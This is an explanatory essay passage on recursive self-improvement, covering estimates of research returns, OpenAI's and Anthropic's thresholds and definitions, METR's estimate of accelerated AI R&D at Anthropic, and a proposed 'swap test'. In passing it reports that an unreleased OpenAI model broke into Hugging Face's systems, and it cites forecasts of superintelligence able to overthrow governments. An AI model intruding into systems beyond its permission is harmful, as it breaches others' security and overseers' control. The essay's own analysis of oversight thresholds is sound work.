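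Progress can also be very fast without exploding. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so this is a fizzle, but software still doubles 30 times in the first year. They estimated, very roughly, that AI was improving by six doublings a year when they wrote, including hardware gains, so 30 doublings would be about five years of progress in one year.

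Some writers would call that an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the term for several years of AI progress compressed into one year through software alone. This definition is based on speed, so it includes bursts of rapid progress that then fizzle out, which Eth and Davidson's definition excludes.

### How large is *r*?

Nobody has measured *r* for AI that does its own research, so the estimates are based on data about human researchers. The research group Epoch AI compared gains in the efficiency of image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2022 with the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

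These figures cover only gains in efficiency, meaning the same result with less computing. Eth and Davidson raised them because AI also gains new abilities, and because improvements made after a model's main training multiply the earlier gains. Their best guess was an *r* of about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty".

That does not account for the computing power that experiments need. When Davidson and colleagues account for it, they give a reasonable range of 0.5 to 2. They also cite a separate estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the toy example, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at 0.5, while the whole series finishes in under four years at 2. They put the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%, if no regulation or other human decision got in the way. A more confident figure in either direction is hard to justify because the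 evidence is so indirect.

They thought acceleration more likely if AI could also improve hardware, and distinguished three kinds of intelligence explosion:

- A **software** explosion needs only better software (about 50% likely to accelerate).
- An **AI-technology** explosion also needs AI to design better chips (about 75%).
- A **full-stack** explosion also needs AI and robots to build the chips (about 90%).

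The explosions that are more likely to accelerate also depend on slower physical work. A full-stack explosion requires building factories, so it could easily accelerate more than a software explosion and still take longer.

### Experiments and training time

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments use computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a sceptic who argues that once the AIs were using their chips as efficiently as possible, extra AI researchers would add little. On this view, progress would also slow, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments. Forethought thinks there is a good chance that this limit would not slow the explosion until its late stages. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms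 have historically reduced the computing power experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them over time.

Training time is another limit. The equations behind *r* treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its models in rounds. It has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the "generation time". If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still accelerate, for instance with gains of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. But it can't become infinite by a fixed date, as it does in the toy example with *r* = 2, unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero.

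Few people expected infinite progress, so this is mainly a correction to the mathematics. It matters in practice, though, because growth over a limited period can't show whether an explosion will continue. How much further companies can shorten each round is also important evidence, and the paper suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it.

The same paper warns that AI progress could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it further, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

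### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls the time from AGI to superintelligence the classic definition of takeoff speed, but finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" "very slippery". She proposes measuring progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work from 2028. This is a rate, whereas Bostrom and Davidson measure takeoff as a length of time. An AI that transformed mathematics and programming but left batteries improving at the usual pace would score low on Cotra's measure.

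In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He then expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He bases this partly on the mathematical problems that AI has recently solved by persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks those strengths help even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake.

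Patel calls his end point "superintelligence", but he sets a lower standard for the term than Bostrom does. His standard is only somewhat higher than the end of Davidson's takeoff, where AI matches human professionals at every cognitive task. An AI that just met Patel's standard would still be early in a takeoff by Bostrom's definition, and would fall well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

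Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel says they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs "more competent than any human expert before 2029". Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Patel's description specifies a level of ability and a deadline, but includes no test for whether progress accelerated. Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree about *r* and still give different probabilities if they disagreed about how soon AI will take over the research.

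In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" will arrive within a year. World output is not close to doubling in four years, so if such a system arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement have also broadened. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "very inclusively", for everything from research in which people do almost all the work to research in which AI does all of it. The term applies whether the AI edits itself or builds a separate successor, and whether the gains accelerate or die out. The paper's early examples of AI helping with AI research include a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks.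 By this definition, recursive self-improvement was under way about a year after Yampolskiy called it purely theoretical.

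## 2025 to 2026: companies, governments and researchers redefine recursive self-improvement

By 2025 the definition of recursive self-improvement had practical consequences. In April that year OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made recursive self-improvement a reason to stop developing a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a different definition in June 2026. That month OpenAI used the term for something it thought was already beginning.

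Three descriptions of AI research help to compare these uses:

- In **AI-assisted AI research**, AI systems do part of the work while people set directions and judge results.
- In **automated AI research**, AI systems do all the work, including choosing what to investigate.
- AI research is **recursive** if its results make the AI better at producing further improvements.

AI-assisted research can be recursive if each new model helps people build the next one faster. Fully automated research might not be recursive, because AI systems could run a whole laboratory and discover only how to make models better at translating poetry, which wouldn't speed up the next round of AI research.

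### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. One of the abilities it covers is "AI self-improvement", meaning an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. There are two thresholds:

- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.
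- **Critical:** the model is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

A model would have reached the Critical threshold if it were a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It would have to keep up this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

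Neither sign quite matches "fully automated AI R&D". A model could make research five times as fast while people still chose the experiments. AI systems could also do all the research without working any faster than the people they replaced.

In May 2026 critics objected that nobody could measure the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not explained how to tell whether two generations of improvement are equivalent, how long "several months" is, or what would make a research agent superhuman. They also thought the speed test would come too late. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress in six months before it had to stop.

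OpenAI needs the threshold to decide when to stop, and the critics are right that the wording is too vague for that. Two people looking at the same series of models could disagree by months about when the fivefold period began, although a fivefold acceleration would probably be obvious in retrospect.

OpenAI later decided to revise the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another approached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as in progress. OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), set out stricter monitoring, alignment and security measures but no new threshold for self-improvement, so the April 2025 wording is the latest known.

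### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark add that "we are not there yet".

The successor can be a separate model that Claude designs and trains from scratch, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI edited itself.

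Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development work, but people still set research directions and judge the results, and gains in efficiency compound. In the third, "full recursive self-improvement", AI systems build their own successors and people mostly check what the systems do. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points towards the second.

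Anthropic's definition specifies who does the work, and does not require progress to accelerate. Under it, AI could speed up its own development for years without recursive self-improvement, as long as people chose the directions. An AI that spent ten years designing a successor with no human help would meet the definition, even if the successor was only 1% better.

Favaro and Clark argue that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, so each person would steer far more research than before. This is a good reason to expect a team to get faster, but not to expect it to keep getting faster. If setting directions were 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, the team could become at most 20 times as fast, because people would still have to do that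 5%. To get any faster, the team would need AI to help set directions too. The essay discusses this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### From "larval" to "full"

OpenAI has used the term more loosely in its public statements than in its framework. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that researchers' use of AI to build better AI was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". As Fortune (2025) reported, he acknowledged that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code completely autonomously.

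A year later OpenAI published a blueprint for US regulation. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in current systems and explains the term as AI speeding up the development of AI. By that explanation, a chatbot that helps an engineer finish a training script an hour sooner is already contributing to RSI, although it would not come close to even the framework's High threshold.

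OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, treats RSI as a matter of degree. The company writes of "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI", and says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The programmer Willison (2026) suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI", and noted that the post never spelled out the abbreviation.

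| | What counts as recursive self-improvement | Must AI do all the research? | Must progress speed up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fully automated AI research | Yes, though the speed test could be met without it | Only under the speed test, by a factor of five |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | AI accelerates AI development | No | Yes, by any amount |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | An AI autonomously designs and develops its successor | Yes | No |

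OpenAI also wants people to stay involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the main challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). This is hard to reconcile with the April 2025 definition. If people choose the research questions, the research isn't fully automated. It might be if they only approve or stop what the AI systems propose, but then their role is small. OpenAI describes its goal as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", which could mean either.

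### Rules that avoid the term

These differences would matter if the term became part of a law. OpenAI wants the US Congress to pass a federal framework that would "prioritize monitoring progress towards recursive self improvement". A regulator using the definition in OpenAI's blueprint would find recursive self-improvement at every company whose engineers benefit from AI, while one using the definition in its *Preparedness Framework* might find none until AI had taken over the research.

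The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models "training other models" among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. The phrase appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The Act does not use the terms "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence explosion". Training other models is easier to observe than recursion, but it is a much broader category. For example, developers often use a large model's answers to train a smaller and cheaper one, which is usually less capable than the large model.

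Anthropic's own safety rules use a rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

1. Overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
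2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company could cross this threshold with people still in charge of every project, because the threshold does not require an AI to build its successor alone. This could happen long before recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's essay uses the term.

### Code, experiments and judgement

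The essay's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code that went into production. Anthropic thinks it is probably too low, because its records omit some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

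This is evidence of AI-assisted research. Engineers still direct and review the work, and the share of code does not measure how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If coding takes up eight days of a 16-day project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project still takes nine days.

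Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, nevertheless infers from the eightfold increase that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

OpenAI has published a similar figure. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Kahn describes the figure as more than three days of research output, which it doesn't measure. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

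Anthropic came closest to automated research in an experiment on AI safety. It asked Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

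The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So this was not quite automated research. It was also not recursive, because nothing in it made the agents better at research.

Choosing what to investigate is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this task, but the results do not show that they choose better than researchers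 in general.

### METR's estimate

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level.

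The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the threshold concerns overall capabilities and METR measured well-defined tasks. Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same doubling would be far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's framework.

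METR's finding is better evidence of recursion than the share of merged code. Anthropic's models appear to be helping the company build better models sooner, and those models can then help with the next ones. But a doubling could also be a one-time increase. Turing Post's test is whether the gains make the next round of research more effective. To answer that, METR would need to show that the speed-up grows as the models get better.

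Cotra's calculation that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly writes that a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away. He notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but also that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if the pace keeps rising, full recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense also requires AI to take over the choice of what to work on.

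### The swap test

Academic researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng published an audit of research on self-improving AI. They found 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving, but only 26 that claim a better improvement procedure. Only four compare earlier and later procedures with the same starting point and budget.

That comparison is the swap test. Imagine a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions. It scores 40% on a set of programming problems at the start and 60% after five rounds of changes. The agent has improved, but it may not have become any better at improving. To find out, researchers would:

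1. keep a copy of the procedure that the agent used to make changes in the first round, and another of the one it used in the fifth;
2. give each procedure the original agent, which scores 40%, and the same amount of computing;
3. compare how far each one raises the score.

If the first procedure reaches 45% and the fifth reaches 52%, the agent has become better at making improvements. If both reach 45%, the agent rose to 60% by accumulating changes that the first procedure could have found.

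Both controls are necessary. An agent that already scores 60% has fewer easy improvements left, so a better procedure might look worse if it started from there. And a later round might achieve more only because it used more computing power.

Passing the test once would not show that the process can continue, because the fifth procedure might be better than the first and still be the best that the agent ever finds. A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers separates bounded refinement from open-ended recursion. A model that corrects its own answer until the answer passes a fixed set of checks is doing bounded refinement, because it then has nothing left to do. Open-ended recursion would require a system to keep finding better ways to improve.

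Anthropic regularly runs a test that resembles a swap test. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Since every model starts with the same code, the later Claude models are clearly better at this piece of AI research. But Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. People also did much of the work of improving the later models.

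A full swap test of a company would be expensive. Two equally skilled teams would start with the same model and the same chips, and each would try to build a better successor, one using last year's AI and the other using this year's. METR instead compared Anthropic's progress in different periods, but the company's staff, methods and computing power also changed between those periods.

### Did the companies change the definition?

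The critics Heusser and Salvaggio accuse AI companies of changing what recursive self-improvement means. The history of the term partly supports them. Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI that rewrites itself, and Yampolskiy counted people's use of AI to build better AI as only "indirect" improvement.

OpenAI's description of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the two meanings can differ. The company called it its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Futurism contrasts this with machines that continually rewrite their own code, and explains that OpenAI's team had used early versions of the model for jobs such as debugging its training. In Yampolskiy's terms, that is indirect improvement at most.

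One reply is that the idea never required a single program to rewrite itself, since Good's ultraintelligent machine designs other machines. Journalists often connect Good's idea to recursive self-improvement too. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) quotes his prediction of an intelligence explosion and then calls the process "recursive self-improvement". Kahn distinguishes the two terms, describing the explosion as something that recursive self-improvement might set off.

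The reply works for Anthropic's definition, because an AI that designs and develops its successor without help is doing what Good described, although Good's machine was also far more intelligent than any person. It doesn't work for the definition in OpenAI's blueprint, because in Good's argument the machines do the designing. Good never used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so his essay shows only that the idea of machines building better machines is older than seed AI.
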